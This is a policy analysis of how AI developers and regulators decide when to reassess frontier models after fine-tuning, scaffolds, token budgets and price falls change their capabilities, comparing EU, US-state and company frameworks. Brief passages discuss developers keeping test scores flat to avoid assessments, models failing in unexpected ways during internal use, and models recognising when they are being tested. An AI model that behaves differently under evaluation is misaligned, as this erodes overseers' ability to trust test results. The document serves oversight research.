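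The state laws impose a weaker duty than the Code because reassessment depends only on whether there is a modified version of the model. Under the Code, it depends on whether the company's reasons for considering the model safe still hold, and the Code lists kinds of change that could undermine them. However, the state reports are public, while the Code requires companies to publish only summaries of their Model Reports, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

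### Models used only inside the company

Companies often use models internally before releasing them, or without ever releasing them. Kwon and Casper point out that these models may have fewer safeguards and more access than the public versions, for instance to private code or to the systems that launch training runs. A company can also fine-tune an internal model continually, because no customers depend on a stable version. The model may go from experiment to everyday use without a clear transition, leaving no natural date for an assessment.

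Both state laws require large developers to review their risk assessments when they decide to use a frontier model "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines "extensively", which could refer to the number of users, the number of tasks or how much the company relies on the results.

Large developers must also send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They usually do so every three months, but SB 53 lets a developer specify another reasonable schedule. The summaries can reveal changes that never led to a public release. But Kwon and Casper note that developers don't have to include the underlying test data, and that neither law provides a way to verify the summaries. New York will also require large developers to register every two years, which will identify the companies but not the models they use internally.

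EU law is less clear about models that a company never releases. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin when a provider places a model on the market. According to an explanatory recital, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper conclude that most models used for real work inside a company would therefore fall under the Act. They don't think the Act's exemption for systems built solely for scientific research covers models that speed up commercial development.

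They also write that, for models used only internally, the AI Office would mainly receive the company's general safety framework, because the Code requires a detailed Model Report only when a company places a model on the market. But if internal use counts as placing a model on the market, the company should owe the detailed report as well. Until the Commission or a court settles whether it does, a company can argue that it has no deadline for reporting on an internal model, however often it retrains the model.

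### Many small changes

Kwon and Casper's main criticism of reassessment rules is that a company can judge each of many small changes immaterial, even if together they make the model much more capable. This problem affects both the Code and the state laws, because both leave the judgement to the company. In their example, a company assesses an internal system in January, then fine-tunes it every day in February while adding tools and changing how staff use it. By March the system's abilities may be very different, but no single change has met the company's own criteria for disclosure.

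Whether an update requires a new assessment depends partly on which version the company compares it with, as with Cursor's frequent checkpoints. Suppose the company treats an increase of three percentage points on a cyber test as material, and each monthly update adds two points. If it compares each update with the previous version, no update is material, even though the score rises by 12 points in six months. The second update would require a new assessment if the company compared it with the last fully assessed version, because the score would have risen by four points.

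The Code's wording suggests that companies should compare a model with its last fully assessed version. The test in Measure 7.6 is whether the justification in the Model Report still holds, and that justification rests on the model as the company assessed it. A company that looked only at the latest change would not be applying this test. But the Code doesn't explicitly require comparison with the last fully assessed version, and the AI Office may not learn which method a company used unless it asks.

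The similarly-safe exemption could allow the same gradual drift. A company might compare a second model with the first and a third with the second, accepting a minor increase each time. The Code doesn't expressly forbid such a chain, but it appears to prevent one by requiring a reference model to have completed the full assessment, which an exempt model may not have done.

The six-month report partly solves the problem. It is due on a fixed schedule, and the exception for unchanged models doesn't contain the word "materially", so a company can't avoid the report by saying that every change was small. In the example, the company would have to report the full 12-point increase within six months. It would have to base the report on an updated full assessment and include a log of changes to the report. The AI Office could then compare the new results with the old ones, request more samples of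 the model's output or run its own tests.

Six months is still a long time for a model that changes often. A model updated as often as Cursor updates Composer would go through almost 900 checkpoints between reports. The report also relies on tests that the company designs and runs, so a small token budget or a poor scaffold could cause the company to miss the same gains twice. And the report doesn't cover models below the threshold, or published models that other companies modify without using enough compute to become providers themselves.

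The rule may not apply for long even to leading models, because it covers a model only while it is among its company's most capable on the market. For example, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 ten weeks after Mythos 5.1. If Mythos 5.1 is no longer among the company's most capable models by March 2027, no six-month report on it will be due. Customers may keep using an older model while tokens become cheaper and outsiders build better scaffolds for it. Under the Code, the model's developer then has to repeat the full assessment only if the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that the original justification no longer holds.

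## What AI developers commit to and what they do

AI companies wrote reassessment policies before lawmakers did, and the earliest company policies were the most precise. Anthropic's September 2023 policy and Google DeepMind's May 2024 policy both set numerical rules for when to test a model again. By late 2026, both companies had replaced the main numbers with their own judgement of whether a model had become much more capable.

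### The first numerical triggers

Anthropic originally promised to test its models for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", even during a training run. It also promised to test every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* aimed for tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

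Effective compute was an attempt to count better methods as well as bigger training runs. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) defines it by comparison with a baseline model. A new model's effective compute is K times higher if the developer would have had to multiply the baseline's training compute by K to get the same performance on the relevant tasks. Suppose the baseline took 10^25 operations, and a new model took 2 × 10^25 with a better training method. If the old method would have needed 4 × 10^25 to reach the same score, then

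K = (4 × 10^25) / 10^25 = 4

and the new model is due for testing, although its raw training compute only doubled. The idea is the same as Davidson and colleagues' compute-equivalent gain, and Anthropic's policy links to their study. Google DeepMind's version used scaling laws to combine model size, the amount of data, algorithmic progress and compute in one number.

Models keep improving between tests, so both companies wanted a safety buffer. Anthropic aimed to design tests that would raise an alarm at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If a model was just below that point, its effective compute could increase fourfold before the next test and still be only two-thirds of the dangerous level. Google DeepMind wanted a buffer of at least sixfold, but it also planned to test only after each sixfold increase in effective compute, so a model could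 be very close to the dangerous level by the next test.

Later gains could use up these buffers. A single cheap technique at the upper end of Epoch AI's range would improve a model as much as a 20-fold increase in training compute, exceeding a sixfold buffer. Anthropic partly addressed this problem by counting a model as dangerous if it could become dangerous through post-training techniques that cost less than 1% as much as its training. This definition covered fine-tuning, scaffolds, tools and prompts, but only the best techniques Anthropic knew of at the time.

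For tests of whether a model could act autonomously, Anthropic's 2023 policy also set a maximum inference budget of roughly $1,000 per attempt, about the cost of eight hours of an expert's work. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts. Testers could stop early if the model was clearly making no progress, and had to raise the budget to allow for known efficiency improvements that they hadn't yet implemented. The $1,000 limit was about 100 times the average cost of the AI Security Institute's 50-million-token runs. Because the limit was set in dollars, it would also allow more tokens as prices fell.

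### From three months to six

In October 2024, Anthropic changed the calendar trigger to six months. A model now needed a comprehensive assessment if its effective compute had grown at least fourfold or six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. Anthropic said it used calendar time because it had no metric for the effect of these improvements. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could also order an assessment at any time.

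The rule applied to existing models as well as new ones, and elicitation methods included better prompts and scaffolds, so a released model could become due for reassessment even if its weights had not changed. The policy also compared each model with the last one to have had a comprehensive assessment, so small improvements would eventually add up to enough to trigger a new one.

But the amount of progress made in six months can vary widely. Epoch AI cited a growth rate for reasoning models of tenfold in post-training compute every four months. At that rate, compute would grow about sixfold in three months and 32-fold in six, so doubling the interval allowed much more change between assessments.

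Anthropic published a review of its first year under the policy alongside the 2024 revision. It had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline, and said that the delay had allowed better elicitation. Some tests had lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. In one domain, Anthropic hadn't designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because it couldn't confidently predict one. The company judged that none of these lapses posed more than a minimal risk.

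The missing techniques matter more than the three days, because a test without repeated attempts may miss an ability even if it is on time.

### Anthropic's current policy

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped the fourfold and six-month triggers. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July instead requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers every model publicly available on a chosen date no more than 30 days before publication. It must include evidence about each model's capabilities, though Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together.

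This schedule covers more models than the six-month report under the EU's Code of Practice, which is due only for a company's most capable models. An older Anthropic model stays in the Risk Reports as long as the public can use it. But the policy doesn't require new tests of that model with larger token budgets or newer scaffolds, so Anthropic could repeat its old results.

Anthropic's policy requires it to publish an analysis between Risk Reports when it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than all the models whose risks it has already analysed publicly. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model used inside the company poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The policy doesn't list inference compute or scaffolds as triggers.

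Analyses in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models, count as public analyses. Anthropic could therefore make many small updates and analyse each in a system card, with none significantly more capable than the one before, even as the gains add up. Under the 2024 rule, it would have compared each update with the last comprehensively assessed model. The regular Risk Reports limit how long the accumulated gains can go unexamined, but they set no limit on the size of those gains between reports.

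Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a Risk Report is adequate and what to do about deployment. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The report needs approval from the board and the trust only if Anthropic's case depends heavily on arguing that other companies' models already pose similar risks. An outside review is required if the trust requests one, or if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and its public version omits important information.

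### Google DeepMind's current policy

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, requires a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. For later versions, the company carries out a smaller check when a post-training run ends. This check covers information such as the model's origin, size and scores on general benchmarks, and may include lightweight tests of dangerous abilities.

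A later version needs another full assessment if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if Google DeepMind believes that the increase could materially undermine its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. This last condition is close to the wording of the Code of Practice, which Google has signed.

The company compares each new version with the last fully assessed checkpoint, so small gains can add up until they require another full assessment.

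In the framework, Google DeepMind says that it tries to test with appropriate amounts of inference compute and scaffolding, so that its results also apply to the systems people are likely to build with the model. It sets alert thresholds meant to give a warning before a model reaches a dangerous level, and may test more often if progress is too fast for this buffer. But the smaller check wouldn't start when a customer uses a larger token budget or an outsider builds a scaffold, because neither involves a post-training run. Google DeepMind would have to notice the gain through its monitoring after release, or have left a large enough buffer beforehand.

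The company itself decides whether a change is material. The responsible governance function can also exempt low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, from the full assessment.

### OpenAI's reviews between stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, OpenAI keeps the model in a sealed-off environment. A model needs a review before staff can use it and another before release. While staff use the model, OpenAI tests its alignment (whether it behaves as intended) and monitors it closely. After release, OpenAI focuses on preventing misuse and misaligned behaviour at scale.

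The review before staff use gives OpenAI a clear date for assessing an internal model. Kwon and Casper found that such a date is missing when companies move models gradually from experiments into everyday work. The review also lets OpenAI learn from a small group of users before a public release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case from July in which a model trained for long tasks failed in new ways during limited internal use. The existing pre-deployment tests hadn't caught these failures, so OpenAI paused access and used them to build new tests. The failures were unwanted actions, so they are only indirect evidence that staff use would reveal an ability that the tests had missed.

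OpenAI has also proposed making further training itself a trigger, before there is an updated model to test. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI described this as an aspiration and was still working on a framework for it.

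Customers can spend more on inference or build a better scaffold without triggering any of these reviews, since neither moves the model to another stage. OpenAI can learn of the resulting gains through monitoring after release, outside research and investigations of serious incidents, which its *Frontier Governance Framework* lists among the evidence for its risk assessments. As a signatory of the Code of Practice, OpenAI must also update its Model Report if a gain materially undermines its safety justification.

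The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent can require safeguards and halt a release, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that follows OpenAI's restructuring. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and at other times had asked for more information before its final review.

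| Company | What starts a new assessment | Role of inference compute and scaffolds | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three to six months since the last Risk Report, or a release judged significantly more capable | Not listed as triggers | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Google DeepMind | A new frontier model, or a material gain found after a post-training run | Part of testing, but not triggers | The company, with exemptions from its governance function |
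| OpenAI | A move from research to staff use, or from staff use to release | Neither causes a move between stages | The nonprofit's committee can delay or halt a release |

### What happened with point releases

Developers have assessed point releases, such as the update from Claude Mythos 5 to 5.1, more often than the old calendar rules would have required. Anthropic documented version 5 in June. Under the calendar trigger in its 2024 policy, an assessment completed that month would not have needed repeating until December, but the company published a new system card for version 5.1 in September.

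In that system card, Anthropic reused several biology scores from the earlier snapshot that didn't refuse harmful requests. Those scores would be too low if later training had added relevant abilities. Testing a non-refusing version of the final weights would avoid this problem, but it would require further training and another round of tests.

The inference limits are also hard to compare with those in other tests. The number of tokens in a turn can vary greatly, so readers can't tell from Anthropic's limit of 300 turns on ExploitBench whether the model could use more or fewer tokens than in the AI Security Institute's cyber tests. Anthropic's second set of runs, in which the software prompted the model to continue, measures the effect of one small change in elicitation but not of a larger limit.

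OpenAI tested the August versions of GPT-5.6 separately, and SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra. These tests also examined new weights shortly before or at release, when a developer can still postpone a launch or change the safeguards.

A developer can also revise a rating because it has better evidence. OpenAI first judged that GPT-6 Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. On 1 September, the company reported in *Path to Astra* that it had concluded after more tests that the model did reach this level. A model at this level, given "the right tools and access", can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The rating therefore describes what the model can do with suitable software around it. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model at this level and needed stronger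 safeguards.

OpenAI made that revision while preparing to release the model. Raising the rating of a model that millions of people already use would be more disruptive. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, if the company discovered that it had underestimated a released model and that the model could pass the tests for dangerous abilities, it would stop offering the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. The 2026 policy has no equally specific procedure for this situation.

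### How outside reviewers graded the frameworks

Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, graded twelve companies' safety frameworks in December 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* uses 65 weighted criteria, based on practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they organise decisions. The researchers gave each company a percentage on every criterion and published the quotations and reasoning behind each score.

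Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. The reviewers calculated that a company adopting the highest-scoring practices on every criterion would have scored 54%. Much of the shortfall therefore came from companies not doing what a competitor had already committed to.

| Area | Best practices combined | Median company |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 75% | 20% |
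| Reducing risks | 54% | 21% |
| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 39% | 17% |

Two of the study's standards apply directly to improvements after training. Companies should build safety margins into their thresholds, because dangerous abilities could appear unexpectedly. They should also keep checking whether their safeguards work, since a better scaffold can require new safeguards even if the model stays the same. The lowest combined score was for risk analysis, which covers thresholds and their margins. One company did much better on a related point, scoring 75% for matching its testers' elicitation to the resources of likely attackers.

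These grades measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. The reviewers looked mainly at whether a commitment existed, not how good it was, and they acknowledge that their scoring was partly subjective. Anthropic's grade predates the 2026 rewrite of its policy, and Google DeepMind's predates version 3.1 of its own, so neither grade covers the company's current policy.

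### Why developers prefer judgement

One reason to drop a fixed testing schedule is that frequent deadlines can reduce the quality of testing. Anthropic says its three-month schedule forced teams to put frequent tests ahead of more thorough ones and better methods. Its own lapses give this some support, since it spent the three extra days on elicitation. But the lapses are a better argument for a longer interval or more staff than for dropping the schedule. A company could also run automated tests often and save the thorough ones for when the results change, as Anthropic's 2024 policy provided.

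Another reason is that fixed methods go out of date. In 2024, Anthropic removed a rule on how much compute to spend on elicitation, along with the sixfold buffer, and told its testers to match the efforts of likely attackers instead. It argued that the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. Google DeepMind likewise says that its assessments will often involve subjective analysis. OpenAI now considers its first framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

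This is a strong argument against using effective compute as the only measure. Effective compute worked best for pre-training, and even Anthropic couldn't express the gains from fine-tuning and scaffolds in the same unit. But uncertainty about the size of later gains is also a reason to test more often, because a company that can't predict an improvement can only find it by testing.

Anthropic had originally committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Its main argument for the 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy is that the world could become less safe if it paused while less careful developers continued. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite accepts that it moves away from hard commitments and takes significant responsibility for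 the change. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objects that Anthropic broke promises many people had relied on for important decisions.

The competition argument is about what a company should do after finding a danger. It gives little reason to test less often, because a company can retest an existing model without stopping training new ones. But retesting takes staff and compute, and finding that a model needs stronger safeguards can delay a product.

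Relying on judgement also makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept its commitments. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. The SaferAI reviewers found that phrases such as "as appropriate" leave regulators little to verify. The old effective-compute trigger wasn't much easier to check, because Anthropic measured effective compute itself. A calendar deadline is easier to check, because anyone who knows the dates of two assessments can tell whether the second was late.

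## Proposals for reassessment triggers and their costs

A calendar deadline is easy for outsiders to check, but a model can change a lot between deadlines, so developers, regulators and researchers have used or suggested other reassessment triggers. Some depend on what the developer does, such as adding training compute or new tools, and others depend on test results, outside discoveries or prices. No single trigger catches every kind of gain.

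### One model over twelve months

Suppose a developer trains a model with 4 × 10^25 operations, assesses it and starts selling access on 1 January. The model completes 5% of a set of cyberattack tasks at 2 million tokens and $2 per attempt. Its success rate then rises for three reasons.

| Date | Event | Success rate at $2 per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Release | 5% |
| 1 March | The developer releases a reinforcement-learning update that took 2 × 10^24 operations | 15% |
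| 1 June | Another company publishes a better scaffold | 25% |
| 1 December | Tokens cost a tenth of January's price, so $2 buys 20 million | 43% |

The December figure uses the rate in the AI Security Institute's illustration, about 5.4 points for each doubling of the token budget. The gains from the update and the scaffold are assumptions. Adding the three gains is a simplification, because a new scaffold might fix the same mistakes as the update or make better use of the extra tokens. A tenfold fall in price in a year is also faster than the cuts seen so far for unchanged models.

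Finally, suppose the model needs another full assessment whenever its success rate has risen ten points since the last one. A perfect set of triggers would respond to all three events.

### Added training compute

Compute is a convenient trigger for reassessment because developers know in advance how much they plan to use and can schedule testers. Anthropic and Google DeepMind once promised new tests whenever effective compute had grown by a set multiple, and the EU uses total training compute to decide which models have extra duties. OpenAI's proposal of September 2026 would apply earlier, before a developer continues a frontier reinforcement-learning run.

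In the example, the March update adds 5% to the model's training compute. A trigger set at 5% would catch it, but one set at a third, like the EU's test for modifications by other companies, would not. Neither trigger would catch the scaffold or the price cut. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* suggests a lower threshold for models trained to reason at length, which would bring more models under the rules but wouldn't determine when to test them again.

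Developers can stay below a compute trigger by splitting an update into small runs, unless the rule adds them up. They can also train on the answers of a larger model, whose own training compute usually doesn't count. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites four more ways to avoid a compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging a model that is already trained, and using more inference compute. A rule that counts the compute used to produce the starting weights, as the EU's does, covers much of the reuse, but no count of training compute can cover inference compute. As training methods improve, the same amount of compute also produces a larger gain, so each year a fixed trigger allows larger gains without a reassessment.

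### A jump on cheap automated tests

A developer can run a quick set of benchmarks after every change and do a full assessment only if the score rises by a set amount. The Code of Practice and Google DeepMind's framework both contain versions of this. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Ord suggests that regulators could use tests of specific tasks, run with large inference budgets, to decide which models deserve attention at all. He notes that the EU's AI Act would allow this but California's SB 53 would not.

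This trigger measures capability more directly than compute does, and it would catch the March update. If the testers kept January's settings, it would miss the other two events. The score would stay at 15% for the rest of the year because neither the scaffold nor the price changes the weights. Testers would catch the June gain only if they ran the model in the new scaffold, and the December gain only if they raised the token budget as prices fell.

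A developer could avoid a full assessment by keeping the model's benchmark score flat. It could choose benchmarks on which the model already scores close to 100%, test a version that refuses many of the tasks, or compare each update only with the one before. Having an outside body pick the benchmarks and keep some of them secret would make the first method harder. Comparing every update with the last fully assessed version would prevent the third.

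### Higher token limits and new tools

Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set for one call to the model, and test for dangerous abilities at that maximum. Outsiders could check the declaration using signed specifications of the service and logs kept for auditors. If the developer later raised the maximum, the old tests would not cover the new one. Goemans and colleagues suggest that companies adopt internal policies requiring an extra review before they deploy a model with extended reasoning.

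In the example, this trigger never goes off. The developer changes neither its token limit nor its tools, the scaffold belongs to another company, and the lower price lets customers afford more tokens without raising the limit.

A limit on each call also does little to constrain an agent, because, as Caparelli Piochi points out, one agent task can involve hundreds of calls. Five hundred calls of 100,000 tokens each would use 50 million tokens, the budget in the AI Security Institute's capture-the-flag tests, and no call would exceed a declared maximum of 100,000. A limit on the total for a task would be more informative, but the developer may be unable to tell which calls belong to the same task, especially if a customer spreads them over several accounts.

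The trigger is still useful because it applies to changes that the developer plans and controls, so the developer can run the tests before making them. Declaring a very high maximum at the start to avoid later reviews does no harm if the developer tests the model at that level.

### Elapsed time

With a six-month interval, the developer in the example would reassess the model on 1 July and 1 January. It would find the effect of the March update after four months, the effect of the scaffold after one month, and the full effect of the price cuts one month after the last cut. With a three-month interval, it would find each gain within a month, but it would have to run two more assessments a year.

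Elapsed time is the only trigger that works even if nobody notices a change, but the assessment has to use the latest scaffolds and a current token budget. A developer that reran its January tests would meet the deadline but measure only the effect of changes to the weights. It could also release a big update just after an assessment, leaving the update untested until the next one. If the duty covers only a developer's best models, as under the Code, the developer could avoid reassessing a model by releasing a more capable one before the deadline. When nothing has changed, testers spend weeks confirming an old result.

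### Incidents and outside discoveries

Goemans and colleagues propose that developers reassess a deployed model when someone finds a new technique for getting better performance from it. Developers could learn of such techniques by following research papers, software repositories, social media and leaderboards for agents, such as those for the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench. They could also work with outside groups that track how people use models and exchange information about attackers.

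This is the only trigger that would respond to the June scaffold straight away, and only because the company published it. A criminal group would keep a good scaffold to itself, and the developer might then learn of the gain from an attack, too late to prevent the first victim's losses. This trigger would probably miss the December price cut, which could matter without anyone discovering anything.

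A duty that begins when a developer becomes aware of a discovery gives developers a reason not to look for one. The Code partly counters this by requiring monitoring and forbidding retaliation against outside evaluators who follow its rules. A developer outside the Code could still use its terms of service to discourage the people most likely to find a problem.

### A fall in price

Goemans and colleagues see developers starting to test for what a person with given resources could get out of a model. What that person could get changes when tokens become cheaper, so the standard implies reassessing models when token prices fall, even if it doesn't name a figure. Anthropic's 2023 testing limit of $1,000 per attempt worked in a similar way.

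A simple price trigger would require new tests when the price of a model's tokens falls to a third of what it was at the last assessment. In the example, a gradual fall to a tenth of the original price would trigger reassessment twice, but the March update and the June scaffold would not trigger it.

List prices are easy to manipulate. A developer could keep the published price and offer large customers a private discount, or include heavy use in a monthly subscription. A rule would therefore have to use the lowest price available to a large buyer. Published weights have no single price, so an official would have to estimate the cost of running the model from the cost of renting chips. The trigger is also of little use for assessing the risk from attackers who were never limited by money.

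The table compares the triggers. The calendar row applies if testers use the latest scaffolds and prices, and the row for automated tests applies if those tests keep January's settings.

| Trigger | March update | June scaffold | December price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute up by 5% | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Jump on automated tests | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Higher token limit or new tools | Missed | Missed | Missed |
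| Six months elapsed | Four months late | One month late | One month late |
| Outside discovery | Missed | Caught if published | Missed |
| Price down to a third | Missed | Missed | Caught |

A developer could combine automated tests, monitoring for new scaffolds and a price trigger. That would lead to three or four full assessments in the example year, depending on how the price fell. Assessing every three months would lead to four, so event-based triggers save little work in an eventful year but much more in a quiet one. They also fail without warning when nobody notices the event, so it makes sense to keep a six-month deadline as a backup. If the six months restarted after each full assessment, the deadline would add no work in the example.

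### Testing for later gains before release

Some later gains are predictable enough to measure during the pre-deployment assessment. Noam Brown, who helped develop OpenAI's first reasoning models, gave a talk on this, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. In the abstract, Brown argues that single scores hide trends that matter for safety. He says the talk will include proposals for plotting performance against compute and for updating companies' safety frameworks to account for realistic heavy use.

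If the developer in the example had also tested at 20 million tokens in January, it would have seen a success rate of about 23%. It could have decided then whether that was acceptable, and the later price cuts would not have required another assessment. For 100 tasks with ten attempts each, the larger budget costs $20,000 instead of $2,000, a small increase that is worth paying to remove one trigger.

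Allowing for future price falls costs much more when the attacker is wealthy. If a tester assumes that the attacker can spend $1,000 per attempt, allowing for a tenfold fall in price means testing at $10,000 per attempt, or $10 million for a thousand attempts. The tester would have to use far fewer tasks, or test at smaller budgets and extrapolate. Extrapolation is risky on long cyber tasks, where models were still improving at the largest budgets that the AI Security Institute tried.

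A curve measured in January also applies only to January's weights and scaffold. For the rest, the developer needs a safety margin, which means treating the model as if it had already made the gains expected before the next assessment:

assumed capability = measured capability + expected later gains

Suppose the developer decides that a success rate of 30% would require stronger safeguards, and that it could foresee the whole year correctly. If the next assessment were six months away, it would add 20 points for the update and the scaffold, estimate a success rate of 25%, and release the model as it is. If the next assessment were a year away, it would estimate 43% and need the stronger safeguards from the start. More frequent assessments allow a smaller margin, and a developer that wants to retest less often can accept stronger safeguards at release instead.

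The Code requires a safety margin but does not specify its size, which is hard to set. Anthropic dropped its sixfold buffer for that reason. If the margin is too large, customers have to put up with filters against abilities that the model may never acquire.

Better forecasts of capability gains would help developers decide when to reassess a model. Goemans and colleagues consider forecasting most promising for inference compute, where researchers have begun to find regular scaling patterns. Gains from scaffolds are harder to extrapolate, although experiments can measure how much known techniques add. Gains from restricted data and equipment are hard even to measure today. Goemans and colleagues caution that developers can't yet base safety decisions on forecasts, though Anthropic and Google DeepMind are investing in the methods.

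In the example, the December gain would be the easiest to forecast and the June gain the hardest. The March update is in between, since the developer at least knows what training it has planned. A developer could record its forecasts at release and compare them with the results of the next assessment. After a few rounds, the size of its past errors would be a better basis for the margin than intuition.

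### Approving planned changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces a related problem with medical devices that use machine learning. A company that sells software that finds strokes in brain scans may want to retrain it every few months, and a new application for each version would take longer than the retraining. In December 2022, Congress explicitly authorized the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. If a later change follows the plan, the company can release it without another application.

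In its guidance for AI software, finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks companies to include three things in a plan. The first is a description of the changes the company intends to make. The second is an account of how it will develop, test and release them, including the results a new version must achieve. The third is an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, alone and in combination. For the stroke software, the plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners as long as accuracy on a set of unseen scans doesn't fall. The plan wouldn't cover a version that fails the test or a change that gives the device a new intended use.

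The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems treat planned changes similarly. For the invented model, a plan might allow reinforcement-learning updates on office and coding tasks if the success rate on the cyberattack tasks stayed within five points of the January result. The March update raised that rate by ten points, so the developer would need a full assessment before releasing the update. An update that raised it by two points could be released the same day. A plan could also cover price cuts, down to the price at which the largest tested budget becomes affordable.

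Unlike a stroke detector, which has one job, a general-purpose model might learn to do more things than anyone can list. The plan would therefore have to set limits on the model's results in tests of dangerous abilities instead of describing each permitted change. Even then, an update could add an ability that no test covers. A developer also cannot plan for a scaffold that someone else will write.

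Developers would also have a reason to ask for generous limits, and a regulator with few technical staff might grant them. But the two sides would negotiate the limits in writing before release, using the same data. Under the present rules, the developer mostly decides by itself whether a change was material, after it has made the change.

The FDA's guidance also distinguishes changes made to every copy of a device from changes that adapt each copy to a particular hospital or patient. This distinction could become useful if a model learned separately from each customer. A plan could then limit how much any copy may change before the developer has to test it.

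### The pacing debate of late 2026

In the autumn of 2026, the heads of the leading companies debated the broader question of how fast AI development should go and what should have to happen before the next step. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines possible US legislation. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI systems that improve AI, and measures to pace frontier AI development as a whole. He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not reach more advanced AI first.

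The speed limit is a waiting period before a company may use a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Michael Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that Amodei suggests a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself. Anthropic also said it would delay pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks.

The waiting period would create time to assess a model that is so far used only inside the company, but it can't replace the triggers above because it doesn't delay release to customers. Fourteen days is about as long as METR had with Mythos 5.1, and 60 to 90 days would allow time to repeat tests that went wrong. How much the waiting period helps depends on whether a large reinforcement-learning update counts as a new model. If it doesn't, a company could immediately use the updated model for its own research.

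Embedded evaluators could make triggers less important for internal models. Amodei describes them as having access similar to that of employees. An evaluator who works at the company every day could see a model improve without waiting for a formal notice, if the company shares the relevant results.

OpenAI's leaders prefer to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published on 30 November, presents such limits as a way to keep people in control. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would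 happen to a company that ignored it.

They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, following an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text, and that later methods mainly harness it. To calculate perplexity, a tester gives the model N tokens of text it has never seen and records the probability it assigned to each correct token. The average loss is

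L = −(1/N) Σ ln P(correct token)

and perplexity is e^L. A model that always predicted the next token with certainty would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

OpenAI tests its models on private code that it keeps out of their training data. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on this code and that models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If the losses use natural logarithms, they correspond to perplexities of 2.7 and 2.1. GPT-3.5's uncertainty about the next token was roughly that of a choice between 2.7 equally likely tokens.

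*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. He also expects models in that range to recognise more often that someone is testing them, which would make cheap automated tests less trustworthy. He wants developers to agree not to cross a first limit until they can better understand and monitor their models. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that developers would agree on common tests and ways to check one another's safety claims.

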